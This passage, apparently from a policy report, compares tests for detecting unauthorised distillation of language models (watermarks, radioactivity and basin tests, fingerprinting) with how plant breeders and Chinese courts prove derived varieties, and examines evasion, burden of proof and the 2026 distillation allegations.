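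Watermarked examples must also make up a good part of the training data. With the three-token watermark, the test did no better than chance when 10% or less of the examples carried the mark, and it detected more than 90% of students once 75% did. Chang and colleagues fine-tuned their students with adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters, and detection fell from 100% with a large adapter to 16% with a small one.

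The false-positive rate is an average over all the keys a provider could choose, but a provider needs to know the rate for the key it actually uses. When Chang and colleagues set the threshold for a 5% rate, the typical key flagged about 4% of runs by innocent models, but one key in ten flagged about 10% or more, and the worst flagged about a quarter. Some of this spread is due to chance, since they tested each key on only 129 innocent runs. Even so, a provider should test its key on many innocent models before accusing anyone.

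The test takes fairly little computing time once the provider has prepared it. Generating and processing answers under 1,000 keys took about 450 hours on a single graphics processor, and testing each suspect model then took about 1.6 hours. But only the provider or someone it trusts can run the test, because the answers depend on a secret key.

### What later training does to the mark

Developers often compress a model so that it costs less to run. Storing each parameter in 8 bits, or deleting the smallest 10% of the parameters, lowered the basin test's detection rate by at most three percentage points. Heavier compression sometimes made the watermark harder to detect, but it also made the student much worse. With the one-token watermark, one 4-bit method cut the detection rate from 100% to 31%, but it also lowered the student's score in school mathematics from 71% to 50%, about what it had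 been before distillation.

Reinforcement learning left the mark mostly intact. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the test still detected every student after further training on mathematics, logic puzzles or following instructions. At a rate of 0.1%, with the three-token watermark, it detected about half of them. But this training moved the students' parameters less than a tenth as far as ordinary fine-tuning did, and each experiment had only 10 to 20 students, so the results do not show that a mark would survive the long reinforcement-learning runs that frontier laboratories use.

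Further fine-tuning on unmarked text weakened detection much more. When Chang and colleagues trained the students on another 1,900 examples, half about programming and half about science, detection with the one-token watermark fell from 100% to 1%. This equalled the false-positive rate, so the test had become useless. After about 1,200 mathematics examples in eight languages, detection was 16%. The extra training did not reduce the students' school mathematics scores, which rose by 5 and 7 points. Many developers would do similar training anyway, without intending to hide a watermark.

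Chang and colleagues argue that the mark is still in the parameters after this training and has only stopped showing in the text. As evidence, they report that a test with access to the students' parameters still detected at least 92% of the students at a 5% false-positive rate. But the examiner in that test used the same answers the students had trained on. In an appendix, Chang and colleagues accept that the result shows the students had retained those answers, not that the watermark had survived. On new prompts, the test's detection rate fell by 41 to 87 percentage points.

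The result could still be useful to a provider that has logged the answers it gave the distiller and can download the student's parameters. But that provider may not need a watermark, since it could test directly whether the student has memorized those answers.

### Making a mark easier to learn

*Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu, Kirchenbauer and colleagues, 2026) describes a watermark designed for students to learn, whereas they pick up ordinary watermarks by accident. The design starts from an older type of watermark, in which the key puts half of the vocabulary on a "green list" at each step and the teacher raises the score of every green token by the same amount. Many of these increases are wasted, because a student is unlikely to use most of those tokens anyway.

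Their version uses a small proxy model to guess which tokens a student would pick up. It builds on antidistillation sampling, the method for making answers harmful to train on, but aims to leave a mark instead of doing harm. The exact calculation would be very slow, so they use an approximation. For each token $t$, the teacher's score changes in proportion to

$$\Delta_t = q_t\,(\mathbb{1}[t \in S] - L)$$

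where $q_t$ is the proxy's probability for the token, $S$ is the green list, $L$ is the proxy's total probability for green tokens, and the bracketed indicator is 1 for a green token and 0 for any other. Suppose $L$ is 0.6. A green token with probability 0.5 gets a boost of 0.2, and one with probability 0.001 gets only 0.0004. A token with probability 0.3 that is not on the list gets a reduction of 0.18. The teacher's changes are therefore concentrated on words that a student might really use.

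To test a suspect, the provider gives it $n$ pieces of text and measures how often the next token is green. If that share is $g$, and half the vocabulary is green, a cautious p-value is

$$p = e^{-2n(g-0.5)^2}$$

With 10,000 pieces of text and a green share of 51.5%, $p$ is about 0.01. The provider can measure the share from the suspect's text or, with fewer queries, from its probabilities.

Xu and colleagues used teachers with 7 billion parameters and students with 3 billion. When the two watermarks left the teacher equally accurate at school mathematics, the new one gave a p-value of 0.01 and the older one 0.09. The new watermark also did better on conversation and programming, and when the student came from a different model family than the proxy.

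The method's main drawback is that it makes the teacher's answers worse. In one experiment, the teacher solved only 52% of the school problems with the new watermark and 47% with the old one. Few customers would pay for a reasoning model this inaccurate, so Xu and colleagues expect providers to use the method only on accounts they suspect of distillation. The student may then train on a mixture of marked and unmarked answers, which weakens the signal.

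### Claude's watermark

Anthropic already watermarks Claude's text, though not because of distillation. It introduced the watermark to comply with the EU's AI Act, according to its *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026). Every Claude model launched since 2 August 2026 carries it. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the watermark now covers many older models and applies worldwide, including when customers reach Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Other providers will probably follow, since Microsoft, Google, Meta and OpenAI are among the roughly 190 signatories of the EU's code on marking AI content, as Lawson reports in *Claude AI Watermark* (2026).

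Neither of Anthropic's pages mentions distillation or reports a test on student models. Claude's watermark is a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, and Chang and colleagues included SynthID in their experiments. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the basin test detected all 50 students with the one-token watermark and 78% with the three-token one. Claude's watermark depends on "a few words" of context, so the 78% figure is probably the better guide, though those students trained only on marked text.

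Several features of Claude's watermark would limit its use against distillers. It is sparser in code and factual text, where the model has fewer equally good words to choose from, and coding is one of the skills distillers most want. Six older Claude models may not carry it reliably if the customer changes the temperature or similar settings. The watermark also contains no information about the customer, so it could not show which account supplied the training data.

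A student model can also pick up the watermark by accident, because its training data may include published text that Claude wrote, translated or edited. The basin test would probably not detect a small amount of such text in a web crawl, since it performed badly when no more than 10% of the data carried a mark. For the same reason, it could miss a laboratory that mixed millions of Claude's answers into a much larger dataset.

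Anthropic accused Alibaba of collecting answers from May to July 2026. The more immediate problem is that the watermark did not exist then, so the watermark cannot help show that Alibaba's models learned from those answers.

### How close the tests come to frontier models

DeepSeek-R1 is about 80 times as large as the biggest student in the watermark experiments. Those students learned from 1,900 examples, while DeepSeek used about 800,000 for each of its distilled models. Rawat and colleagues came closest to realistic conditions by testing a 70-billion-parameter student that DeepSeek had trained on its full dataset. They also tested R1 itself, but had no known answer to check the result against.

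Scale may help detection in one respect, because the students that learned the most were generally the easiest for the basin test to detect. But a frontier laboratory might distill several teachers into one model and then continue training it for months. The experiments cover only small parts of that process.

A positive result from any of these tests would also show only that the suspect learned from the teacher, not how much it learned. DNA similarity at least gives an estimate of how much of the initial variety a plant has kept.

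In the table, "1 token" and "3 tokens" refer to the length of context on which the watermark depends.

| Test | Access needed | Largest student tested | Accuracy | Main known limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert routing | Text, or the student's parameters | 7 billion parameters | Right in 9 of 9 pairs from text, 8 of 9 from parameters | Only chooses between two students |
| Earlier version | Output probabilities of the suspect and an earlier model | 70 billion | Right teacher for 26 of 26; distillation detected in 19 of 26 | Needs reasoning traces; more false accusations with unfamiliar teachers |
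| Shadow models | Output probabilities, or the suspect's next-token choices | 3 billion | All detected at a 2% false-positive rate | Needs the training questions and method; one teacher tested |
| Open-weight students | Student's parameters and teacher's interface | Image models only | 20% to 71.2% better than earlier methods | No test on language models |
| Radioactivity (2024 method) | Text and the watermark key | 8.2 billion | 29% (1 token) and 1.3% (3 tokens) detected at a 0.1% false-positive rate | Weak at low temperatures and with long contexts |
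| Watermark basin | Text and teacher's answers under the key | 8.2 billion | 79% (1 token) and 45% (3 tokens) detected at a 0.1% false-positive rate | Fails on other subjects, after more clean fine-tuning, or with little marked data |
| Antidistillation fingerprinting | Text or output probabilities, and the key | 3 billion | p-value of 0.01, against 0.09 for an older watermark | Makes the teacher's answers worse; weaker in mixed data |

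## Comparing evasion by breeders and by distillers

A test that works on an unsuspecting distiller may fail on one who has prepared for it. Breeders have known for two decades that a competitor may compare the DNA of their plants with that of its own, and some plan their crosses accordingly. Distillers can prepare their training data in a similar way in far less time.

### Staying under the threshold

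Maize breeders in the United States and France have agreed on red, orange and green zones for the genetic distance between a new line and a competitor's. The zones are part of the trade's arbitration system. Breeders also use them to avoid working too close to competitors' material, according to *Do New Breeding Techniques in Ornamentals and Fruits Lead to Essentially Derived Varieties?* (Krieger, De Keyser and De Riek, 2020). The International Seed Federation (ISF) has two similarity thresholds for maize, 91% and 95%, which create three similar zones.

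Most of this avoidance serves the law's purpose, because a breeder who needs a lower similarity usually has to do more breeding to bring in more of another plant's genome. But she can also lower the similarity without copying less, by choosing a more distant second parent. A line that keeps 75% of a protected line's genome is about 92.5% similar to it if the two parents differ at 30% of SNPs, but only 90% similar, which is low enough to avoid the restriction, if they differ at 40%. She could also pick offspring that differ from the protected line at the published markers. An examiner can counter that fairly easily by testing other markers, since the seed still contains the whole genome.

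A published threshold for models would encourage the same behaviour, and the distiller could check its own score before release. For example, it would normally have everything required to run the test by Rawat and colleagues.

A single threshold would also be inaccurate. Rawat and colleagues found one that gave the right verdict in 85.5% of 76 trials on students they trained themselves. When they applied it unchanged to seven public students of DeepSeek-R1, it was right in 15 of 28 trials, one more than expected from guessing. Thresholds fitted to the other R1 students were right in 26 of 28, but a regulator could not publish a suitable threshold for every future teacher.

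A provider with a watermark can safely announce the p-value at which it will accuse someone, because a distiller cannot calculate its own p-value without the secret key. If the threshold were instead based on how much the teacher's data contributed, a laboratory could stay below it by producing more training data of its own. That kind of avoidance would be more useful, because the laboratory would do some of the work that the rule is meant to stop it from skipping.

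### Changing the surface

Making a small change like the spot on the apple leaf, or "cosmetic breeding" as Krieger and colleagues call it, is quick. Breeding a new ornamental or fruit variety by crossing can take up to 20 years, but a grower who propagates plants on a large scale will easily notice a mutant and can sell it at once. Newer techniques such as genome editing also let the breeder choose the change.

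However, DNA tests are good at detecting cosmetic breeding. Even after several edits, a plant bred from a single parent remains genetically very close to it. Under the English ruling on Tang Gold, a breeder can escape the restriction by changing an essential characteristic, but such a change is often a real improvement rather than a disguise.

The distiller's equivalent is to have another model rewrite the teacher's answers before training on them. The content stays roughly the same, but the wording, which carries the watermark, changes. Some rewriting is meant to clean text for training rather than to hide anything. Anthropic counted 770,609 exchanges over ten days in June 2026 in which Zhipu passed captured reasoning back through Claude for this purpose. Doing this with one of today's watermarked Claude models would watermark the text again.

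Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, measured what rewriting does to both the watermark and the student. They trained a 7-billion-parameter student on 200,000 watermarked answers, then repeated the training with answers that an ordinary paraphrasing model had rewritten. (Pan did the work as an intern at Zhipu, but the paper calls for stronger watermarks.)

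How much rewriting weakened detection depended on the watermark. For an older scheme that used one preceding token, 30,000 tokens of the student's text gave a median p-value of about $10^{-78}$ before rewriting and $10^{-7}$ after, which is still very strong evidence. For SynthID, the Google scheme behind Claude's watermark, the p-value rose from about $10^{-28}$ to 0.015, which an accuser could hardly rely on, especially after testing many models.

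Rewriting also made the student much worse at open-ended tasks. Its scores on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, writing and reasoning, were 15% to 32% lower than after ordinary distillation. The student scored 2.64 out of 10 before distillation, between 3.86 and 4.24 after ordinary distillation, and between 2.90 and 3.40 when it learned from rewritten answers. Rewriting therefore removed between 44% and 84% of the gain from distillation, depending on the watermark. The losses on two multiple-choice tests were usually much smaller.

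Pan and colleagues also tried methods aimed at the watermark itself. These removed the trace in every setting, and one left the student about as capable as before.

More recent evidence suggests that even ordinary rewriting need not harm the student model. In 2026, Chang and colleagues had a Qwen model rewrite reasoning traces. Student models trained on the rewritten traces solved more than 77% of school mathematics problems, compared with 68% to 69% for those trained on the originals. The table shows the percentage of student models detected at a 5% false-positive rate, for watermarks that depended on one, two and three preceding tokens. Each figure comes from only 15 to 20 student models.

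| Strength of rewriting | Basin test, using text only | Test using parameters and the teacher's original traces | Test using parameters and the rewritten traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100, 100, 100 | 100, 100, 100 | 100, 100, 100 |
| Mild | 100, 100, 90 | 93, 100, 100 | 100, 100, 100 |
| Moderate | 33, 15, 5 | 53, 55, 55 | 87, 100, 100 |
| Aggressive | 13, 15, 0 | 7, 5, 10 | 33, 55, 55 |

Moderate rewriting was enough to defeat the text-only test in most cases. The test in the last column did much better, but it requires the rewritten traces, which normally only the distiller has.

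The two studies found different losses in the student's performance from rewriting, and their methods differ in too many ways to show why. Chang and colleagues used a newer rewriting model, filtered its output for quality and tested mathematics instead of conversation. Their rewriting model may also have improved the reasoning, acting as a second teacher. If so, rewriting will probably reduce the student's performance less as freely available models improve.

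Rewriting may be less useful against answers designed to be poor training data. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) describes a defence that alters the style of a teacher model's reasoning traces. Students trained on the altered traces still did poorly in mathematics when the traces were first reworded with the paraphrasing model that Pan's team used. But distillers can also adapt by giving more weight to the most instructive traces. *The Distillation Game* (2026) reports that antidistillation sampling is much less effective against a distiller that does this than against one that weights all traces equally.

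### Mixing sources

A breeder can dilute a protected variety by crossing it with others until no parent supplies almost all of the genome, and can then sell the result freely. But it is hard to keep the traits that made the protected variety worth using. Suppose its flavour depends on ten genes in different parts of the genome, and the other parent has an inferior version of each. A pure line bred from the cross has about an even chance of getting each good version, so only about one line in 1,024 will have all ten. If the breeder then crosses that line with a third parent, she faces the same odds again and must spend several more seasons growing and selecting plants. Genetic markers can help her find the right plants earlier, but only if she knows which genes matter.

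Mixing teacher models carries no such penalty, and laboratories have a good reason to do it even if nobody is trying to detect them. The NSA, CISA and FBI report that Chinese companies try to take the best capabilities of each American model. They name Claude and Gemini models as sources for MiniMax's M2, and say that Moonshot has used Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models.

Mixing also makes each teacher harder to detect. Pan and colleagues kept the amount of training data constant and increased the number of teachers, each with its own watermark key. Detection became steadily harder, while the student's performance stayed about the same. In a separate experiment, two teachers used different watermarking schemes, and the tests still found both marks, but with far weaker evidence. When two teachers used the same scheme with exactly opposite keys, the marks cancelled out, but companies that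 chose their keys at random would almost never end up with opposite ones.

A distiller that drew equally on ten teachers would get only 10% of its training data from each, which is too little for the basin test to detect a three-token watermark. The more learnable watermark designed by Xu and colleagues is generally easier to detect in mixtures than the older type, but not when the marked share is very small.

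Tests that need no watermark have a similar problem. Rawat and colleagues validated their test on students of a single teacher and left combinations of teachers to later work. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) describes a method for tracing parts of a student's reasoning to its teacher, but when a student has several teachers, the method can only partly identify what each one contributed. In one example, data from R1 and from Alibaba's QwQ had different effects in different subjects. This would make it even harder to apply a contribution rule to several teachers.

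Providers could respond by combining their results. If five of them ran independent tests on the same student and each got a p-value of 0.05, Fisher's method, a standard way to combine p-values, would give about 0.0009. That would be strong evidence that the student had learned from at least one of the five, though it would not show which.

### Going through intermediaries

A breeder trying to evade the original breeder's right gains little from using an intermediary, because the right extends down a chain of derived varieties and the DNA still links the plants to the original variety, however many people have handled them. She would gain more by moving to a country where the original variety has no protection.

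AI providers rely mainly on contracts and account controls, which intermediaries can get around. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors. These came from people who had used Claude through applications or routing services, which logged their conversations and sold them. SenseTime would not have needed an Anthropic account to get these transcripts, though it allegedly also used Claude to write its distillation software and monitor training runs.

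According to the same report, MiniMax set up a proxy service through a shell company that does not disclose its owner. The service offers models from Anthropic and OpenAI but none from China, not even MiniMax's own. Anthropic infers that MiniMax created it to collect conversations for training. The hidden ownership is suspicious, but the choice of models is weaker evidence, since customers in China can easily get Chinese models without a proxy.

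Other laboratories sent requests that came from their own customers. Anthropic accuses DeepSeek of secretly passing on requests from people who used certain coding tools, and Xiaomi of replaying its users' sessions through Claude. Xiaomi had offered its MiMo-V2-Pro model free for a trial period, and most of the replaying began as the trial was ending. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi made the offer to attract developers' conversations. These requests come from real people doing varied work, so they are probably harder to recognise than thousands of variations on one prompt.

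These methods have drawbacks. A laboratory that buys transcripts gets answers only to what the users happened to ask, which may not cover the skills it wants most. One that relays requests also hands its customers' secrets to a competitor, and may well lose customers who find out. According to Anthropic, the requests that DeepSeek relayed included live credentials for a Russian government database, and Moonshot passed on surveillance footage from a user whom Anthropic believes to be connected with the Chinese military.

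Blocking one route achieves little if the traffic automatically switches to another, as the NSA, CISA and FBI say it does. Even if companies compare what they see, a legitimate user's conversation may look normal until somebody sells it months later.

A watermark is more useful in this situation because it stays in the text through any number of sales. A test could show that SenseTime's next model had learned from Claude's answers, but not who had sold them or whether SenseTime knew how the seller got them. The mark would be less useful if a laboratory trained on another student model's answers rather than on Claude's. Xu and colleagues describe the mark a student picks up as a diluted version of the original, so a second student would probably inherit very little of it.

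### When evasion is expensive

Evasion is much slower for breeders than for distillers. Pan and colleagues needed about 32 hours on eight graphics processors to rewrite their 200,000 answers. At that rate, rewriting 800,000 examples, the number in DeepSeek's dataset, would take a little over five days. Long reasoning traces would take longer, but a large laboratory could use hundreds of processors. If the student model still failed the laboratory's own tests, the laboratory could rewrite the data and train again within weeks. A maize breeder has to wait for the next generation to grow, and a breeder of fruit trees may wait years for a new tree to bear fruit.

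The breeder is also trying to separate markers from valuable genes on the same chromosomes, and those that lie close to each other are usually inherited together. An answer's wording is much easier to separate from its content, so a distiller can often remove the evidence in the wording and still train a model on the content.

Evasion can still serve the enforcer's purpose if it lowers the student's performance. A provider mostly wants to stop a competitor from cheaply gaining an ability that was expensive to develop. If rewriting destroys more than half of what a student would have learned, the provider keeps much of its lead even if nobody detects the distillation. Like a maize breeder whose competitor stays in the green zone, it receives no licence fee.

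However, a watermark has this effect only on distillers who expect a test to catch them, because others have no reason to rewrite the answers. A distiller may also be able to make up the loss by collecting more answers, although that gives the provider more chances to notice the distiller's accounts. The benefit disappears if rewriting leaves the student as good as before or better, as in the experiments by Chang and colleagues. The distiller then pays only for some computing time, while the provider loses its lead and the evidence that its model was distilled.

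## Proving derivation in a dispute

The best evidence of how someone made a plant variety or a model is usually in their own files. An outsider's test can suggest how it was made but seldom proves it, especially if the accused prepared for the test. Plant breeders therefore let the accuser begin with a test. If the result is strong enough, the accused has to disclose their files or risk losing the dispute.

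### Who has to prove what

The holder of the right in the initial variety brings the dispute, and UPOV lets the holder start with evidence of either predominant derivation or shared essential characteristics. In "some situations" the second breeder may then have to prove that the new variety is not essentially derived, for instance by disclosing its breeding history. UPOV does not define those situations, so courts and trade bodies have to define them.

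The seed industry's federation, ISF, is more definite about when the burden of proof shifts. According to Bruins, any one of three findings is enough: strong similarity in appearance, strong genetic similarity, or differences confined to a few simply inherited characteristics. The second breeder can answer that the variety is not predominantly derived, or that she never used the initial variety or anything essentially derived from it. Once a maize line passes the lower similarity threshold, ISF also looks at breeding records, appearance and combining ability (how well the line performs as a parent of hybrids).

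This division of labour makes sense because the holder can buy the suspect seed and measure it, but only the second breeder knows which plants she crossed. An innocent breeder should have field books, dates and perhaps leftover seed of the parents.

ISF tells its members to try conciliation or mediation first and then go to binding arbitration. Seed World reports that ISF keeps a list of 13 international experts who can serve as arbitrators. In May 2024, ISF added its special rules for derivation disputes to its arbitration system. *Update from ISF on implementation of the EDV concept* (Csörgő, 2024) reported that October that no case was known to have reached formal dispute resolution since UPOV adopted its new notes, though at least one pair of breeders was in discussions. The threat of arbitration may be enough to make breeders settle, or they may not find these cases worth bringing.

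### How Chinese courts use marker counts

China has had many more disputes. Its courts accepted 4,521 first-instance plant variety cases between 2019 and 2025, according to China IP Law Update's *China’s Supreme People’s Court Issues Guidelines for Ascertaining Technical Facts* (2026). The Supreme People's Court's June 2026 guidelines cover whether the suspect seed is the protected variety, whether someone used the protected variety as a parent, and whether the suspect variety is derived from it.

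To decide whether two samples are the same variety, judges start from the number of markers at which they differ. If the samples differ at no markers, the court treats them as the same variety. If the number is below the critical value but close to it, the accused has to prove that the plants differ in their characteristics.

In a gardenia case, a laboratory compared a plant sold as "Wujinxue" with the protected variety "Xiangxue" at 46,131 markers and found differences at 44. The Supreme People's Court accepted this as preliminary proof that the two were the same variety. The sellers lost because they did not produce adequate evidence to rebut it, as China IP Law Update's *China's Supreme People's Court Releases 2026 Typical Cases of Technical Fact-Finding* (2026) reports.

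Proving parentage is closer to proving that one model was distilled from another. If a laboratory reports "suspected kinship", the court may provisionally accept that the accused used the protected variety as a parent. Even if the laboratory is unsure, the court may find against an accused who only denies using the variety and offers no breeding records. *China's Supreme People's Court publishes typical cases on judicial protection* (2026), an article by the law firm CMS, describes a case about the maize variety WH818 in which a parentage test shifted the burden to the accused in this way.

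China began applying a derivation rule to farm crops only in July 2026. Under the Ministry of Agriculture and Rural Affairs' guidelines, *农业植物实质性派生品种判定指南* (2026), a variety with several parents counts as derived if its genetic similarity reaches the crop's threshold, unless its breeder can prove another origin. Below the threshold it counts as independent, apparently even if the holder has other good evidence of derivation. This disadvantages a holder whose competitor backcrossed twice and then chose the offspring with the lowest similarity.

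FAS China's *China Launches Essentially Derived Varieties System with First Set of Ten Crops* (2026), a report from the US Department of Agriculture's staff in Beijing, describes the system as placing the burden of proof on the original holder, unlike other countries' systems. Some international seed companies worry that this and the reliance on Chinese standards will put them at a disadvantage. The concern about the burden seems overstated. The holder must pay for a test and submit the first evidence, but ISF expects that too, and in both systems a high enough similarity shifts the burden to the other party.

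A dispute over the maize line NP01154 shows why the choice of markers needs rules. A Beijing laboratory repeatedly found only one difference at 40 standard markers, according to Mondaq's *Landmark SPC Ruling Sets Important Precedents and Applies Punitive Damages*. The first court preferred a supplementary test that supposedly showed more differences. The Supreme People's Court reversed the judgment. It allows extra markers only when the first result is close to the critical value and scientists have already validated the link between those markers and the plant's traits. Without this limit, a defendant could keep adding markers until enough of them differed.

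### Samples, reference plants and laboratories

The accuser normally obtains the suspect seed and has to show where it came from and how it was stored. Chinese courts encourage accusers to have a notary witness the purchase but do not require it. For the reference plant, they prefer a standard sample that the authorities have kept since registration, and use the holder's own plants only if no official body has such a sample. The two sides can agree on a laboratory; otherwise, the court picks one. In derivation disputes, neither the laboratory nor its staff may breed plants. Seed World's *China EDV System Begins With First 10 Crops* (2026) reports 28 recommended testing organisations.

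In a case about the wheat variety Bainong 207, the first court rejected the rights holder's test because the reference sample had no number and nobody could tell where it came from. On appeal, the Supreme People's Court ordered a new test against the sample in the national collection, and the rights holder won.

A rice case depended instead on where the suspect sample came from. UPOV's *Cases of Judicial Protection for Intellectual Property Rights in Seed Industry* (2021), a set of summaries by the Chinese authorities, describes a company that relied on official tests clearing seed from its own stock and sales outlets. The court's test used seed bought in front of a notary and identified it as the protected variety. The Supreme People's Court saw no contradiction, because the laboratories had tested different batches.

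The holder of an anthurium variety lost because its test used markers chosen from too few varieties. It sold more than 200 varieties but gave the laboratory only ten to choose the markers from. The suspect plant matched the protected one at all 29 markers, but the Supreme People's Court gave the result no weight because those markers might not tell other anthuriums apart. A field trial found differences in 12 of 40 traits, and an expert could not separate the effects of genes and growing conditions. The holder bore the burden of proof, so this uncertainty counted against it.

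### A procedure for models

A hypothetical procedure for distilled models could borrow most of this:

1. **Deposit.** Before any dispute, the provider gives a neutral examiner a copy of the teacher or a large stock of its answers, along with any watermark key. It also deposits a daily hash of its logs. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing the file changes the code.
2. **Trigger.** The provider presents logs that link a developer to large-scale collection, or a positive result from a test whose prompts and threshold it fixed in advance.
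3. **Repetition.** The examiner obtains the suspect model independently and repeats any test.
4. **Disclosure.** If the evidence holds up, the developer shows the examiner its training data, the records of where the data came from, and the versions of the model it saved during training.
5. **Findings.** The examiner reports whether the data included the teacher's answers, how many, and at what stage the developer used them. If the developer refuses or has no records, the tribunal may presume that it trained on them.

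The examiner should get access as an anonymous customer where possible. A developer that recognised the examiner's account could route the examiner's questions to a model that was not distilled, much as the rice company's own stock passed a test that its retail seed failed. For an open-weight model, the examiner can download the public release. The examiner also needs to know about any system prompt the company adds to every conversation. It can change a model's style, as the growing conditions may have changed the anthurium.

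If a provider has logs but no test result, the examiner could search the developer's data for the logged answers, perhaps on the developer's own computers, and report only the matches. This search would reveal little about how the developer trains its models, but it would miss answers that another model had rewritten, so a positive test should justify a fuller search.

Trade secrets are the strongest reason for such limits. A developer's choice of training data is among its most valuable secrets, and a company could accuse a competitor just to see it. Seed companies have a similar fear, and ISF does not support a central database of maize profiles. China's ban on breeding by testing laboratories would be harder to copy, because many of the people who could examine a frontier training run work for a frontier laboratory or may want to. The examiner would at least have to be barred from joining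 either side for a long time. Disclosure could also harm the provider, since its logs contain customers' conversations, and a distiller who obtained the watermark key could use it to remove traces of the watermark from its data.

**Fabricated records** are easier to detect for plants than for models. Apart from rare mutations, a pure line can only carry genetic variants that its parents had, so a laboratory that can get the claimed parents can often disprove a false pedigree. A model developer could delete a dataset from its records or relabel the teacher's answers as the work of contractors. The examiner could resume training from a saved version of the model with the declared data and check whether the result is close to the next saved version. This is affordable for a short fine-tuning run but not for months of reinforcement learning. The tribunal should also be suspicious if a reliable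 test for derivation is positive and the declared data cannot explain the result.

Some honest developers will have no records. In a Chinese case about the maize variety SBS902, a seed company denied producing the variety on certain fields but could not account for what it had grown there, and the court presumed infringement. A commercial seed grower should have those records, but a student who merged three public models may not. A presumption against small developers would probably catch more people who kept poor records than people who copied. The EU's AI Act already requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, but a summary is too coarse to settle such a dispute.

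The provider's evidence needs as much scrutiny as the developer's. A breeder cannot easily forge the DNA in a competitor's seed, but a provider writes its own logs. It could invent traffic, or open accounts itself and attribute them to a competitor. A daily hash of the log would prove only that the provider had not changed it afterwards, so the examiner would have to compare the log with the records of payment companies, cloud companies and network operators.

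The watermark key is another risk, because a provider that could choose its key after seeing the suspect's text could try 1,000 keys and expect about one to give a p-value of 0.001 or lower by chance. The provider therefore has to deposit the key before using it, for much the same reason that the maize court restricted extra markers. Someone other than the provider should also choose the models on which the test is calibrated, or the provider will have the same problem as the anthurium holder.

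### What a positive test is worth

Suppose that in a hypothetical market of 200 models, 10 learned from a certain teacher model without permission. A test with a true-positive rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 5% would flag, on average, 9.5 of those 10 and 9.5 of the other 190. Half of the flagged models would be false positives, even though most people would call a test with those rates accurate. An American civil court normally requires a claim to be more likely true than not, and a positive result alone would fall just short of that standard because it would put the probability of derivation at 50%.

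Now suppose the test catches only 79% of the distilled models but flags just 0.1% of the innocent ones. It would give 7.9 true hits and 0.19 false ones, so about 98% of its accusations would be right. For screening a whole market, a low false-positive rate is worth much more than catching the last few distillers. (The watermark-basin test achieved these rates with its easier watermark on small models, but there is no good reason to expect them from a frontier model.)

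Testing each model against many teachers makes false hits more common. The next table assumes that every provider uses the same test and that its errors are independent. It leaves out cases in which a distilled model matches the wrong teacher.

| True-positive / false-positive rate | Teachers tested | Distilled models flagged | Innocent models flagged | Share of flagged models that were distilled |
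|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% / 5% | 1 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 50% |
| 95% / 5% | 10 | 9.5 | 76 | 11% |
| 79% / 0.1% | 1 | 7.9 | 0.19 | 98% |
| 79% / 0.1% | 10 | 7.9 | 1.9 | 81% |

With ten teachers, an innocent model has a $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%, chance of at least one false match in the first test. The usual correction divides the permitted false-positive rate by the number of teachers. At 0.5% for each teacher, only about 5% of innocent models would get a false match, but the stricter threshold would also miss more of the distilled ones. The correction also has to count tests that found nothing, because a provider that tries six methods or six keys and reports only the one that worked has had six chances of a false match.

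A provider with good logs can use a test that would be too inaccurate for screening the whole market. Suppose logs link 20 of the 200 models to developers that collected the teacher's answers in bulk, and these include all 10 distilled models. The developers of the other 10 were only running benchmarks. If the provider applied the first test to those 20 models, it would get 9.5 true hits and 0.5 false ones, so 95% of its accusations would be right.

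### The evidence published in 2026

To show that another developer's model is derived from its own, a provider would have to prove that the developer took its model's answers, that the developer trained the other model on them, and that this training gave the other model an important ability. Most of the evidence published in 2026 concerns whether answers were taken.

Some of that evidence is detailed, such as Anthropic's account of request metadata that led to particular researchers. A court could test it by examining the logs and questioning the investigators, but the public cannot. China's Ministry of Commerce called the American government's claims "groundless and legally unsound", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). Such a general denial would not help much under the Chinese courts' approach to missing breeding records, though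 the accuser would first have to produce evidence a court could check.

The evidence of training is weaker. Prompts that ask for thousands of reasoning traces suggest that someone is building a training set, but they do not show which model was trained on it. The September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI lists 12 American models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled "to train their R1 and V3 models" between late 2024 and mid-2025. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, and most of the American models came later.

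| Model on the list | First public release | First DeepSeek release it could realistically have helped |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, GPT-4o | March 2023, May 2024 | V3, December 2024 |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | V3-0324, March 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | spring 2025 | R1-0528, May 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4 | May and July 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 | August 2025 | V3.1 at the very earliest |
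| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | V3.2, December 2025 |

The other two entries, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", are not names of OpenAI models. They may be GPT-4.1 mini and nano, which came out in April 2025.

At least eight of the 12 models therefore could not have contributed to the original R1 or V3. The agencies may have meant the whole R1 and V3 families, since DeepSeek kept updating both. That would explain the names but not the dates, because Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 appeared after mid-2025. Perhaps somebody merged the findings on several campaigns into one list and kept the dates of the first. The section on MiniMax has a similar problem, because it names Gemini 3 Pro as a source for M2, which MiniMax released about three weeks before Google released Gemini 3 Pro. The dates would fit a later version, M2.1.

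None of this shows that DeepSeek or MiniMax is innocent, and the agencies may have much better evidence that they cannot publish. But the advisory identifies R1 as the model released in early 2025, and for R1 its list supports at most a claim about OpenAI's older models, a weakness DeepSeek's lawyers would certainly point out.

The advisory also does not always distinguish between taking a model's answers with permission and without it. Its list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI published under a permissive licence. Anyone can download that model and train on its answers without opening an account or breaking OpenAI's terms of service.

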